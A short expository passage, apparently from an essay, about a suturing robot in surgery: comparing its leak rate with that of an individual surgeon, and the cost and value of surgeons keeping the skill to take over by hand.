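Suppose the robot in the trial above does halve the number of leaks. Requiring it to explain every stitch would add little, because the surgeon can inspect the finished join and test it for leaks. A patient would gain more from knowing how the trial's results compare with those of the surgeon who would otherwise operate. If only 1.5% of that surgeon's patients have leaks, the robot is the worse choice for them, even though it is better than most surgeons.

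Human takeover is harder to give up with a suturing robot than with a driverless taxi. A taxi that parks safely can wait for help, but a patient whose bowel is half joined needs someone to finish the operation. The surgeon should probably not adjust individual stitches, because a surgeon less accurate than the robot would often make them worse, but the surgeon needs to be able to stop the robot and suture by hand.

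If surgeons kept that skill by doing 100 of every 1,000 operations by hand, their patients would have 2.5 more leaks than if the robot had done them all. If the robot broke down in 1% of the other 900, surgeons would have to take over nine times. The practice would prevent more leaks than it caused only if it cut the leak rate in those nine operations by at least 28 percentage points. Practising on simulators would be safer for patients, provided it prepares surgeons equally well for a real takeover.
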